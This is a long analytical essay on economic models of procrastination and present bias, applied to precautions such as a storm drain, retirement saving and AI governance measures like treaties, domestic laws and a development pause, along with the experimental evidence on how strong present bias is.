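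Fischer proves that when the reward depends on how much a sophisticated agent works, all of its selves would be better off if each worked slightly more. Each self would give up a little leisure and gain from the extra work of all the others, but despite the agent's foresight, no self can bind the others to do their part. This cannot happen to a sophisticated agent with a single task to do once, because O'Donoghue and Rabin show that at least one self would object to any alternative.

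In another of Fischer's models, which she calls differential discounting, people discount leisure faster than they discount the reward. This too produces a late rush of work, but the agent regrets something different. When the reward depends on the work done, the first self wants later selves to do more in total and to leave even more of it until the end. Forcing such an agent to start early would make it worse off, unless it also did more work in total. Someone who rushes at the last minute may therefore not have present bias in the β–δ sense.

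Fischer's *Read This Paper Later* (1999) models procrastination as plain impatience, treating the leisure left before a deadline as a resource that runs out. This model can't explain why people wish they behaved differently. In a 1984 survey that Fischer cites, nearly two-thirds of American students wanted to procrastinate less on tasks such as writing papers. People who say this know something about their own weakness, so Fischer thinks models with foresight deserve attention.

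### Knowing most of the truth

In a later paper, O'Donoghue and Rabin study how much self-knowledge an agent needs to avoid delaying forever. A partly naive agent plans as a sophisticated agent would, but is wrong about its future β. With a single task, it delays forever if it expects its future selves to tolerate a delay at least one period shorter than the delay it tolerates now. In every period, it wrongly expects the next self to be slightly less willing to wait than it is.

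In the drain example, the householder's true β is 0.9. A householder who expects it to be above about 0.937 in future believes that next year's self will build at once, so each year they choose to wait one more year, and they never build. A householder who expects a β of 0.93 correctly believes that next year's self would also tolerate a year's delay, so they plan as a fully sophisticated householder would and build within two years.

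O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this holds in general, apart from some exact ties. If a task is worth doing now rather than never, an agent whose expected β is close enough to the true β will do it. But they also prove that for any gap between expected and true β, however small, there is some task that the agent will put off forever. Sarver explains that both results can be true because some degree of self-knowledge short of perfect is enough for each task, but no single degree short of perfect is enough for every task.

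Suppose the householder expects a β of 0.91, an error of only 0.01. They will build a drain that saves 10 a year but never one that saves 14. With the better drain, they expect that if they wait they will build next year, and they slightly prefer waiting, by about half a unit on a value of 307. With this error, endless delay occurs only in narrow ranges of yearly savings, such as 13.3 to 14.5, 8.3 to 8.9, and others at lower savings. The fully naive householder never builds for any saving between 3.4 and 14.5. Better self-knowledge therefore helps, though it doesn't guarantee that the householder will build. For the nearly sophisticated householder, a small disturbance such as a cheap quote from a builder may be enough to end the delay.

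A small error in the β an agent expects of itself can accidentally shorten the delay. In Sarver's version of the cinema example, with a true β of ½, an agent who expects a β of 0.62 writes the report on the first Saturday, a week earlier than the fully sophisticated agent. It wrongly believes that waiting would delay the report until the third Saturday, so it starts immediately. But an agent who expects a β of 0.63 writes the report on the last Saturday.

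Asheim objects to such jumps. He thinks it more plausible that the agent acts with a steady probability, which makes the jumps worse. In his example, an agent with a β of 0.5 expects later selves to have a β of 0.6, and so believes that each of them will act with a probability of 7/8. Waiting then looks strictly better than acting, so the agent never acts. Any smaller error about β would have the same effect. The result that near-complete self-knowledge is enough to limit the delay therefore depends on the alternating plans.

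He proposes a different kind of partial naivety, in which the agent believes there is some chance that its present preferences will last into the next period and that it will then carry out today's plan. In the example, an agent who puts that chance at zero acts with a probability of one half in each period. An agent who puts it at one quarter acts with a probability of one third, which raises the average delay from one period to two. The agent eventually acts unless it puts the chance at one half or more.

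In this version, a little naivety causes only a little extra delay. Asheim's agent might also fail to learn from its broken plans because it can attribute each one to bad luck, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin's partly naive agent is certain of a forecast that fails again and again.

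## Ambitious plans, high stakes and precautions that take several stages

The householder with the storm drain has only one precaution to consider and can finish it in one season. Someone facing a larger danger can usually choose between an easy partial precaution and a demanding thorough one, and may have to keep working at it for years. A naive agent can then fail in two new ways. It can skip a good precaution because it plans to take a better one, or do most of the work on a precaution and never finish it.

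### Planning the better task and doing neither

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin give the agent a list of tasks, of which it can do only one, once. A naive agent plans to do the task with the highest long-run net benefit, meaning all its future benefits minus its cost. As with the drain, whether the agent ever does that task depends mostly on how the task's cost compares with its benefit in a single period. The agent can therefore easily put off the task with the highest net benefit forever, while ignoring less costly tasks that it would otherwise have done at once.

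Their example has a fully naive agent with a β of 0.6 and two tasks. One is free and brings a benefit of 11 in every later period, while the other costs 40 and brings 20. With δ at 0.8, a benefit of 1 in every later period adds up to 4. The free task is worth 11 × 4 = 44 in the long run and the costly one 20 × 4 − 40 = 40, so the agent plans to do the free task and does it immediately, since there is no cost to put off.

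If the agent is more patient, with δ at 0.9, a benefit of 1 in every later period adds up to 9. The free task is then worth 99 in the long run and the costly one 140, so the agent plans to do the costly one. Doing it now is worth 0.6 × 180 − 40 = 68, but doing it next period is worth 0.54 × 140 = 75.6, so the agent waits. It faces the same choice every period, so it never does either task, even the free one. Doubling both benefits while leaving δ at 0.8 has the same effect, but doubling them again makes the agent do the costly task immediately.

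| δ | Benefits per period (free task, costly task) | Free task now | Costly task now | Costly task next period | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11, 20 | 26.4 | 8 | 19.2 | Free task at once |
| 0.9 | 11, 20 | 59.4 | 68 | 75.6 | Nothing, ever |
| 0.8 | 22, 40 | 52.8 | 56 | 57.6 | Nothing, ever |
| 0.8 | 44, 80 | 105.6 | 152 | 134.4 | Costly task at once |

In this example, larger benefits do harm only within a fairly narrow range. With δ at 0.8, the agent does nothing if the benefits are between 1.6 and about 2.2 times their original size. It does the free task below that range and the costly one above it. Greater patience is more dangerous, because the agent never acts at any δ above 0.85.

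O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this can happen to anyone who is even slightly naive. For any list of tasks from which such an agent would do one, there is another task that would make the agent do nothing if it were added. The new task only needs a higher long-run net benefit and a high enough cost relative to the benefit it brings in each period. A fully sophisticated agent is immune, as it was to endless delay of a single task. The proof does not show that people often encounter such harmful additions.

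Their everyday example is a person with $10,000 to invest for retirement in thirty years. The money earns 1 percent in a current account. The saver knows of an account that pays 6 percent, and could find one that pays 6.2 percent with some searching. Because retirement matters so much, the saver decides to look for the better account, keeps meaning to start, and may leave the money at 1 percent for years. With only $1,000 at stake, the same person might skip the search and move the money to the 6 percent account.

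### When higher stakes help

Larger benefits make any single task harder for a fully naive agent to put off. But when the agent can choose among several tasks, larger benefits can also lead it to switch to a more demanding one, which it may then put off. Whether they reduce procrastination overall depends on which effect is stronger.

If one task on the list brings more benefit than any other, the agent has no reason to switch again once it plans that task. Multiplying the benefits further can then only help, and a large enough increase always gets the agent to act. More patience may not be enough, because, as with the drain, even the most patient naive agent needs a benefit per period of (1 − β)/β times the cost. With a β of 0.6 and a cost of 40, the agent needs about 26.7 per period, but the costly task in the first two rows of the table brings only 20.

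Some tasks, such as writing a report, can always be done a little better, though each improvement takes more work than the last. The more patient the writer is, the more work a tiny lasting improvement seems to justify. The planned job therefore grows with the writer's patience, and its benefit in any one period becomes small relative to the work. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that if returns diminish far enough, any agent who is at all naive and sufficiently patient will never act.

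Higher stakes reliably help when they raise the benefit of every task by the same amount. The agent's plan then stays the same, but each period of delay forgoes a larger benefit, so a large enough increase always ends the delay. Suppose a householder learns that floods will do more damage than expected. The news makes building more urgent if even a small drain would prevent the extra damage. But if only a large drain would prevent it, the householder may drop the plan for the small one and build neither.

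In O'Donoghue and Rabin's results, greater importance can make delay worse, but it doesn't always. The effect depends on whether a greater danger makes every precaution more valuable or mainly the most ambitious one. The results therefore undermine, as a general rule, the argument that a danger as large as the one from advanced AI is too important to put off.

### A treaty next year or a law this year

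Proposals to control AI differ greatly in ambition. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on developing the most advanced systems, which any serious treaty would require. The much more modest FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, concerns transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

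A government might neglect a modest law because it always expects to negotiate a global treaty soon. As an illustration, suppose the government is a single naive agent with the householder's β of 0.9 and yearly δ of 0.97. A treaty, like the drain, costs 100 and yields benefits of 10 a year. A domestic law costs 10 and yields benefits of 3 a year until a treaty replaces it.

If the law were the only option, the government would pass it at once, since a benefit of about 1.5 a year is enough to make it accept a cost of 10. But the treaty is worth 223 in the long run and the law 87, so the government plans the treaty and, like the householder, puts it off until next year. The law then doesn't seem worth passing, because it would cost 10 and bring in 3 before next year's treaty replaced it. The same reasoning applies every year, so the government ends up with neither the treaty nor the law.

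This depends heavily on the treaty making the law redundant. If the law would still bring its 3 a year under a treaty, it is a separate task, and the government passes it immediately while continuing to put off the treaty. O'Donoghue and Rabin make a related point about quick fixes. Their model lets the agent do only one task, but in practice a person can put a tarpaulin over a leaking roof today and repair it later. They expect this to make people more likely to do something but less likely to do the job properly, because each further day of delay does little harm once the roof is covered.

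A weak law could therefore delay a treaty. With the same β and δ, a government with no law would immediately sign a treaty that brought benefits of 16 a year. If a law already provided 3 of those 16, the treaty would add only 13. The government needs at least 14.5 a year to accept a cost of 100, so it would put the treaty off forever. This model gives some support to campaigners who fear that a weak law will reduce the pressure for a treaty.

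Some legislators see the measures as compatible. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, state lawmakers asked AI companies in September 2026 to agree on a common pace that third parties could verify. They said this would not replace action by states, the federal government or international bodies. Rules on reporting and evaluation would probably also be useful under a treaty, since a country would need something like them to show that it was complying.

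Hopes for a treaty also haven't stopped people from working on smaller measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes American states trying various approaches to AI legislation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill in seven weeks. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, so this is only weak evidence that ambition does no harm.

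The history of that draft suggests that a disagreement about state powers delayed it, rather than hopes of something better. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that she was moved to support it by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with striking hacking abilities.

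The argument also assumes that the modest measure is worth having. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) sets out the case that a slowdown by one country alone does not work. If rivals carried on, a domestic pause might bring almost no benefit. In the illustration, a law that costs 10 and brings less than about 0.34 a year is not worth passing even if no treaty is possible, so a government that holds out for a treaty loses nothing by rejecting it. This objection is much stronger against a domestic halt than against rules for testing models, which can catch a dangerous domestic system whatever other countries do.

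### Starting and never finishing

A treaty also takes several steps, as do many other precautions. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, study a project with two stages, each with its own cost, which brings a benefit of v per period only after both are complete. They concentrate on cases where δ is very close to 1, so that the project is well worth doing. The threshold for a single task then applies to each stage separately, so a naive agent does a stage only if it costs less than

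βv/(1 − β)

With a β of 0.9, this is nine periods' worth of benefit. If the project will bring 10 a period, the agent does any stage that costs less than 90. Suppose the whole project costs 160. If each stage costs 80, the agent finishes it. If the first costs 100 and the second 60, it never starts. If the first costs 60 and the second 100, it completes the first stage, keeps planning to do the second but never does, and so gets no benefit. A time-consistent agent would complete all three versions.

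People who can choose their own schedule tend to choose the worst one. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a twelve-hour job on which a person can work at most eight hours a day. Present bias makes the person want to leave as much as possible for later, so they plan four hours today and eight tomorrow. If they always put off a day of more than seven hours, they will work the first four hours and never finish. They would have finished if they had planned two six-hour days.

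There is no limit to how much effort an agent can waste this way. In an extreme case, a person works for a thousand days at an effort of 8 a day, then never does the last day's work, which would take an effort of 16. Getting some of the benefit early doesn't solve the problem. If the total benefit stays the same, finishing adds less, so the agent is more likely to stop halfway, although its work has then produced some benefit.

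A fully sophisticated agent never starts a project it won't finish, though it may refuse to start a worthwhile one because it foresees giving up. A partly naive agent can do worse than either a fully naive or a fully sophisticated one. It may know itself well enough to finish the first stage, which a fully naive agent would have put off, but not the second.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider work that goes to waste unless the agent finishes right away, such as research notes that the author no longer understands a year later. Waiting then means repeating the first stage and losing two periods of benefit. In the example with stages costing 60 and 100, this is enough to make the agent finish, even if the cost of the second stage rose to 700. If the second stage cost more than 720, the agent would keep repeating the first stage and never complete the second.

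### Quitting in Kleinberg and Oren's model

The agent in those examples always intends to finish. In Kleinberg and Oren's network model, an agent can also abandon a project partway through. There is a reward at the goal, and the agent quits when the remaining cost looks larger than the reward.

Their simplest case is a project with a first step that costs 1, a second that costs 4 and a reward of 7. With a β of ½, the agent initially weighs a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 against a reward of 3.5, so it takes the first step. When the second step is due, its cost counts in full. The agent now weighs 4 against 3.5 and quits, even though the project hasn't changed. It has borne the cost of the first step and gets no reward.

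Delay can also make a project take too much effort to finish. In another of their examples, a student with a β of ½ has three weeks to complete two assignments, for a reward of 16. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no assignment, 4 with one and 9 with both. In the first week, the student does no assignment and plans to do one in each of the following weeks. In the second week, waiting seems to take less effort (1 + 4.5 = 5.5) than doing one immediately (4 + 2 = 6). In the last week, doing both would take 9 units of effort for a reward that counts as 8, so the student drops the course.

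*The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) shows that a slightly less present-biased agent can do much worse than a more biased one. In its example, two runners, Alice and Bob, train for two weeks before a race. An easy workout takes an effort of 1 in either week. A hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race takes 13 after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. Finishing it brings a reward of 27.

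Suppose Alice has a β of 0.49 and Bob has one of 0.51. For Alice, the easy programme has a slightly lower discounted cost than the hard one (7.86 against 7.90), so she chooses it, sticks to it and finishes the race. For Bob, the hard programme has the slightly lower cost (8.10 against 8.14), so he does the first hard workout. In the second week, the hard workout has a higher discounted cost than switching to the easy one (9.51 against 9.16), so he switches. On the day of the race, he faces a cost of 16 for a reward that he values at 13.77, so he quits. Because Bob cares more about the future than Alice, he chooses a more ambitious plan, which he can't keep to.

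An agent that procrastinates but cannot quit can end up paying far more than it needed to. Kleinberg and Oren show this with a version of Akerlof's box problem in which the cost of posting the box grows by a constant factor each day. If β is 0.9 and the cost grows by 10 percent a day, a naive agent keeps waiting, and if it must post the box after fifty days, it pays 117 times the original cost.

*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) shows that if a network contains no copy of the box problem with k or more days, a naive agent's total cost is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the lowest possible cost, and that this limit is exact. With a β of 0.9, the limit is 2.3 times the lowest cost for k = 10 and about 157 times for k = 50. So a project with few chances to postpone can't cost vastly more than necessary, at least if the agent has to finish it.

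*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a sophisticated agent, one who correctly anticipates its own bias, never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, however large the network. With a β of 0.9, that limit is 1.11 times. Overestimating the bias is much safer than underestimating it. If an agent underestimates its bias even slightly, its cost relative to the lowest possible can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the size of the network, as a naive agent's can.

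### Giving up a pause midway

In the models, present bias alone is less likely than it seems to cause this kind of failure in a pause on AI development. The risk seems high because a government must give up some growth every month of the pause, and may lift it before it has done much good.

Suppose a pause must last two years to be of any use, costs the same every month, and the government can only continue it or end it for good. Each month, fewer months of costs remain, while the benefit at the end stays the same. Continuing therefore looks better every month, and a government that was willing to start will finish. It would quit only if a later month cost far more than the earlier ones. With a β of 0.9, one month would have to cost over nine times as much as all the previous months combined. In Kleinberg and Oren's example, the agent quits only because its bias is very strong and the second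 step costs four times as much as the first.

A government is more likely to fail to complete a pause if it can suspend it for a month and plan to resume later. It can then procrastinate on a single stage of the pause, and a much smaller rise in cost is enough to make it do so. Suppose a completed pause would bring a benefit of 2 a month from then on, and β is again 0.9. The government will pay for any month that costs less than about 18. If the pause costs 10 a month in the first year and 20 a month in the second, the government pays 120 over the first year, then suspends the pause, intending to resume after a month, and never resumes it.

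It is unclear whether the cost would rise like that. The paused economy would certainly fall further behind the one people might have had, but lifting the pause would not close that gap, because developers would have to start again from where they stopped. Another month of pause in the second year might therefore cost about as much as one in the first. The monthly cost would rise if rivals outside the pause kept advancing, or if chips improved during the pause and made each month of renewed development more productive.

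Whether the pause has a fixed end also matters. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) studies agents whose bias changes at random from step to step, as a government's might from month to month. In the worst case, such an agent can still waste an exponentially growing amount, depending on how the bias varies. One of the conditions that helps is that every step brings the agent closer to the goal. A two-year pause meets that condition, but a pause that lasts until researchers have made AI safe may not, since they could discover after a year that the problem is harder than they thought. A government that quits then might be right to quit.

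The models also leave out people's dislike of wasting what they have already spent, which is a common reason for not quitting. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) adds this tendency to present bias. In one example, a yoga class has a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, with a further 12 in fees and effort to take the class. A deluxe membership costs 4, with a further 10 in effort. The agents give double weight to money and effort required now, and if they give up, they feel half of any money already spent as a loss.

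The naive agent buys the basic membership and never takes the class, because going feels like a loss of 5 and giving up feels like a loss of only ½. The sophisticated agent deliberately buys the deluxe membership. Going then feels like a loss of 1 and giving up feels like a loss of 2, so it takes the class. Similarly, a government that has defended a painful pause for a year may be reluctant to admit that the sacrifice was for nothing. That reluctance would make a pause easiest to abandon in its first months, but it could also keep a useless pause going.

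Finally, an abandoned pause could still do some good. Nobody subject to it would develop a more dangerous system while it lasted, and safety researchers would keep what they had learned. The two-stage model assumes that the agent gets nothing until the end, so it overstates the loss from abandoning a pause.

Competition could help or hinder precautions. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) models two naive agents racing to finish the same task for a prize. In the version of the box problem where the cost grows by 10 percent a day and β is 0.9, a prize worth about 2 percent of the original cost is enough to create an equilibrium in which both act immediately, though with a prize that small there is also one in which both wait until the end. In AI, however, the main prize at present goes to the company or country that develops the most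 capable system first. A rival's progress therefore makes a pause harder to keep up, unless someone offers a reward for being the first to pause.

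## Evidence that people put off costly precautions

The example of the householder and the storm drain assumes that the householder has a β of 0.9 and doesn't know it. Economists have tested both kinds of assumption in experiments, mostly by paying people to do dull work. They have also studied real precautions, such as saving for retirement. That evidence is harder to interpret because an observer can usually see when people act, but not how much money or effort acting would have taken on the days they didn't.

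### How strong present bias is

Early experiments mostly asked people to choose between sums of money at different dates, as Thaler's questions did. This is a poor way to measure present bias, because people don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. Someone who takes $50 today over $55 next month may simply doubt the experimenter will pay later. Someone who can borrow and save should compare the offer with interest rates, whatever their β. Nobody can save or borrow an hour of unpleasant work, so choices about work are more informative.

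In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited 102 participants at Berkeley for seven weeks of transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, in tasks of just under a minute each. In the first week, participants divided a batch of tasks between the second and third weeks. Each task they put off until the third week became between half a task and one and a half tasks, depending on the terms. In the second week, with the earlier work due that day, they made the same choices again. A random draw decided which choice they had to carry out. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so putting work off did not change the pay.

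When they chose in advance, the 80 people in the main sample assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. On the day, they cut this by about 9 percent, to 24.1. Augenblick and colleagues estimate a β of 0.89 for work. For cash, β was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices they included.

Participants varied widely around these averages. An estimated 56 percent were present-biased about work, but 29 percent were future-biased, choosing to do more work on the day than they had planned. The correlation between participants' β for money and their β for work was close to zero. This further weakens the evidence from Cerrone and Lades's envelope-stuffing experiment, which measured present bias through choices about money. By that measure, more of their students were future-biased (42 percent) than present-biased (39 percent).

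In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 people chose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. The β–δ formula predicts this pattern, and the size of the difference implies a β of 0.83.

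Other studies suggest a weaker bias. *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2024) summarises a meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer of 28 studies that used the same method of dividing money or work between dates. The meta-analysis found no present bias for money. For work, average β was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on how they corrected for bias in the estimates. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) found that at least half of participants were time-consistent when choosing between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones.

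Reddinger's own experiment suggests that the usual method may understate present bias. Workers divided 360 counting tasks between two Wednesdays, choosing once on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. Under the usual method, each choice had a 10 percent chance of counting, and β was 1.01, which means no present bias. When workers knew that their choice on the first Wednesday would count, β was 0.58. In a 2025 version of the paper, Reddinger still reports far greater present bias when the choice is certain to count.

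If that result holds up, it matters for precautions, because their costs are often certain once someone decides to act. But it can't explain all the differences between studies. In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, each choice made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of counting, yet the estimated β was still 0.89.

The householder's 0.9 is therefore a reasonable figure for unpleasant work, but the "now" in these experiments is a single day, and the householder decides once a year. Applied daily, the estimates predict far too much procrastination. Under the rule for a single task with no deadline, a fully naive agent who can act on any day does the task only if its benefits cover its cost within β/(1 − β) days. That is about five days for a β of 0.83, and only 99 days for a β of 0.99. Few precautions meet that condition, yet people do install drains and join pension schemes. Either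 they foresee some of their own delay, or they act because of features of real costs and deadlines that the simplest model leaves out.

### Whether people foresee it

Augenblick and Rabin also asked participants to predict how much work they would choose to do when the day came. Participants chose less than they had predicted, even though the experimenters reminded them of their predictions first. The best estimate is that participants expected their β to be about 1, which would mean they were completely naive about their present bias. Allowing for error in the estimates, Augenblick and Rabin conclude that participants understood at most 24 percent of their present bias.

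A householder who understood 24 percent of the bias would still not build the drain. With a true β of 0.9, this householder would expect a β of 0.976, and in the earlier example anyone who expected a β above about 0.937 put the drain off forever.

The estimate assumes that people discount later pay and later work by the same β, which is doubtful because they treat money and effort so differently. But Fedyk used a similar design in a study published in 2024 and also found that participants overestimated their own β. It was 0.82 to 0.86, while they expected it to be slightly above 1. They expected other people to have a β of 0.87, which was nearly right. A neighbour might therefore predict better than a householder whether the householder will build the drain next year.

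People also seem to have some idea that they will put off work. In the fourth week of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues offered to raise, from 10 to 90 percent, the chance that participants' advance choices would be binding. When this was free, 59 percent accepted. Those who accepted tended to need it more. Earlier in the experiment, they had cut their work on the day by an average of 3.6 tasks from what they had chosen in advance, compared with 0.9 for the others. But when the offer cost 25 cents, 91 percent preferred to stay flexible.

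Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, note that studies of both questions typically find that people are only partly aware of their inconsistency.

It is less clear whether people learn to predict their own behavior. In Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann's experiment, *Learning About One's Self*, participants were naive at first, but after one day of work they revised their predictions about as much as the evidence justified, even when the next job was of a different kind. This is evidence against O'Donoghue and Rabin's suspicion that people learn slowly, and against a model in which the agent stays naive forever. However, these participants had made a definite prediction and soon saw how wrong it was, which rarely happens to someone putting off work on a drain.

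Practice may also help people in ways that the model leaves out. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, paid students in New York to alphabetize long lists of words in their own time. Some had one week to do a single list, while others had two weeks to do up to three. Bisin and Hyndman classified students as present-biased if they described themselves as less conscientious. These students finished later than the others with one list, but the two groups behaved very similarly with three.

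The β–δ model does not predict this. As in the example of the film lover with two reports, repeated tasks can worsen a sophisticated agent's delay. Bisin and Hyndman think that a series of tasks prompts people to plan and set mental targets. Their measure of present bias is indirect, since a person can be careless without being present-biased. But if they are right, people manage routine chores better than one-off precautions.

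### Delay in real precautions

Retirement saving provides some of the clearest evidence outside the laboratory, because researchers can compare what people plan with what they do. Choi, Laibson, Madrian and Metrick surveyed employees at an American company and then checked the company's records. Of every 100 employees, 68 said they were saving too little, and 24 planned to raise their pension contributions within the next two months. Four months later, only 3 of those 24 had done so.

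These employees seem much like the householder who always means to build next year. They could raise their contributions with a phone call or a form, so it is hard to believe that the 21 out of 24 who did not were waiting until it was easier. But some may have forgotten, and others may have told the surveyors what they thought they ought to say.

Brown and Previtero classed employees as procrastinators if they chose their health plan close to the deadline, and found that these employees were also less likely to join a voluntary savings plan. A tendency to delay seems to carry over from one decision to another, but it need not come from present bias, because busy or disorganised people would also delay both decisions.

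The evidence on health care suggests that people can know they procrastinate and still underestimate how much. Bai and colleagues offered people with high blood pressure in rural India contracts under which they put down money and lost it if they did not go to the doctor. Many signed up, which makes little sense for anyone who is sure of going anyway. But the contracts did not increase visits, and many people lost their money. Bai and colleagues conclude that a large share of the patients were partly naive, meaning that they saw they needed a penalty but didn't realize this one was too weak. This fits the model closely, though illness or work they couldn't leave may also have kept poor patients from going.

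There is plenty of evidence that people fail to prepare for disasters, but much less about why. In a 1974 survey by Kunreuther and colleagues of more than a thousand homeowners in earthquake-prone parts of California, only 12 percent had taken any protective measures. Many of the rest may have thought that an earthquake was unlikely, or that the measures were not worth the money. Unless they also kept intending to act, the β–δ model is the wrong explanation, and reminding them of their broken plans would not help.

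### Why completion dates prove little

Researchers often have data only on when people finish a task, so they may treat a rush before the deadline as a sign of present bias. Frakes and Wasserman did so for patent examiners, who have to complete a quota of applications by a fixed date. If an application takes an examiner the same effort on any day, a time-consistent examiner with an ordinary discount rate would not leave so many until the end.

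Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, object that a task is usually easier to do on some days than on others. A person may be tired one day and have a meeting cancelled the next. Someone who delays may therefore be waiting for an easier day, and the value of waiting falls as the deadline approaches.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a time-consistent person with δ equal to 1 has five days to do a job. Each morning they learn what it would cost to do it that day, and every cost from 0 to 10 is equally likely. On the last day they have to do it, at an average cost of 5. On the fourth day they therefore do it if the cost is below 5, which has a 50 percent chance. This makes the average cost of reaching the fourth day with the job undone 3.75, so on the third day they act only if the cost is below that. Working back in this way gives the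 chance that someone who hasn't yet done the job will do it on each day:

| Day | Acts if cost is below | Chance of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 30% |
| 3 | 3.75 | 38% |
| 4 | 5 | 50% |
| 5 | any cost | 100% |

About 16 percent of such people finish on the last day. They have no present bias and were only unlucky on the first four days, but an observer might call them procrastinators.

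Heidhues and Strack prove a stronger result. They assume that the costs and benefits of doing the task come from the same distribution every day, and that the observer knows the exact chance of completion on each day. Whatever its β, an agent in their model never becomes less likely to act as the deadline approaches. Conversely, for any pattern in which the chance of acting never falls, and almost any β and δ, some distribution of daily costs and benefits reproduces the pattern exactly. This holds for both sophisticated and fully naive agents. A researcher therefore can't learn anything about present bias from completion dates alone, however many they collect.

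One of their examples is a parking fine due within thirty days. A time-consistent driver and a sophisticated driver with a β of 0.8 face slightly different distributions of daily costs. Their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and both have just over a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid before.

Researchers can still estimate β by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but the estimate then depends mostly on that assumption. Heidhues and Strack consider a time-consistent agent, whose true β is 1, and give the researcher perfect data, the correct δ, and the true average and spread of the payoffs. If the researcher assumes one of four standard but incorrect shapes, the estimated β falls between 0.56 and 0.82. The wrong model can also fit the data so well that the researcher could not detect the error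 from the data. More data does not necessarily help, since in a variant with a naive agent whose true β is 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the number of periods grows.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know how much people value being able to wait. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking taxpayers, at several dates, what they would pay to have someone else file their return immediately, with no effort on their part. The value of being able to keep waiting should fall quickly as the deadline approaches if people are waiting for an easier day, and more slowly if they are putting off an unpleasant job because of present bias.

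Even this takes a lot of data. In their example, five periods of answers from a time-consistent agent fit any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the researcher knows δ. Twenty periods are enough to identify β, but only if the researcher knows δ from another source. A more practical test is to compare people's predictions with what they do, as Augenblick and Rabin did. Hoping for an easier day can justify waiting, but if a person's expectations are accurate, their predictions should not repeatedly err in the same direction.

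The proof covers tasks like paying a fine, where finishing early brings no extra benefit. The storm drain is different because its savings start once it is in place. Heidhues and Strack say that researchers can in theory learn something about present bias from such tasks as paying a fine, since a present-biased person might want to impose an early deadline on themselves. They expect people would pay so little for one that the bias would still be hard to detect.

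### Changes of plan

Strack and Taubinsky extend the objection to experiments in which people make a plan and later revise it. They discuss a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which about half of the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did when the snack arrived. Time-consistent people could also behave this way. Suppose each person has a 20 percent chance of having overeaten that day, in which case the healthy snack will be better by 5 units. Otherwise, the unhealthy one will be better by 1. In advance, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 units, but on the day 80 percent of people will want the unhealthy one.

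People may also do less work than they planned because they learn, between planning and acting, how tired or busy they are. Strack and Taubinsky use figures close to those of Augenblick and colleagues, in which people plan to do half the work on the first date but do 45 percent on average. These figures fit a present-bias parameter β anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what people learn in between and how quickly the work becomes tiresome. Adding data on who chooses to restrict their own later choices still does not identify β.

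The extreme values require rather contrived assumptions, and it would be odd if chance events made work look worse on the day in study after study. But the shift is only a few tasks, so modest surprises could explain much of it. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, also found that people often changed their plans for reasons beyond impatience and present bias, and that many wanted to keep their options open.

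In the version published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can measure inconsistency when they can price people's choices in something whose value to people does not change between planning and acting, such as money received much later. In their earlier version, they judged that Augenblick and Rabin's experiment plausibly meets this condition, because participants chose how much to work at different wages. The experiment's β of 0.83 therefore has a firmer basis than most other estimates, though it comes from only 100 people.

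### Which assumptions hold up

The best-supported assumption is that people choose to do less of an unpleasant task when the work is for today than when it is for a later date. The size of this bias is uncertain, but most estimates of the present-bias parameter for work lie between about 0.8 and 1, where 1 means no bias. There is also good evidence that people underestimate the bias when they predict their own behaviour, at least until they have had some practice.

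The evidence for delay is much weaker when the cost is money. Building the storm drain takes money, but also the trouble of finding builders and living with the mud. The experiments suggest that the householder would be more likely to put off the trouble than the payment. They also give less direct support for expecting delay when a precaution mainly means giving up income, as a pause in AI development would. But the evidence may be weaker only because people in experiments don't spend a few dollars the moment they receive them. Giving up something they would have enjoyed today could still feel like the unpleasant work.

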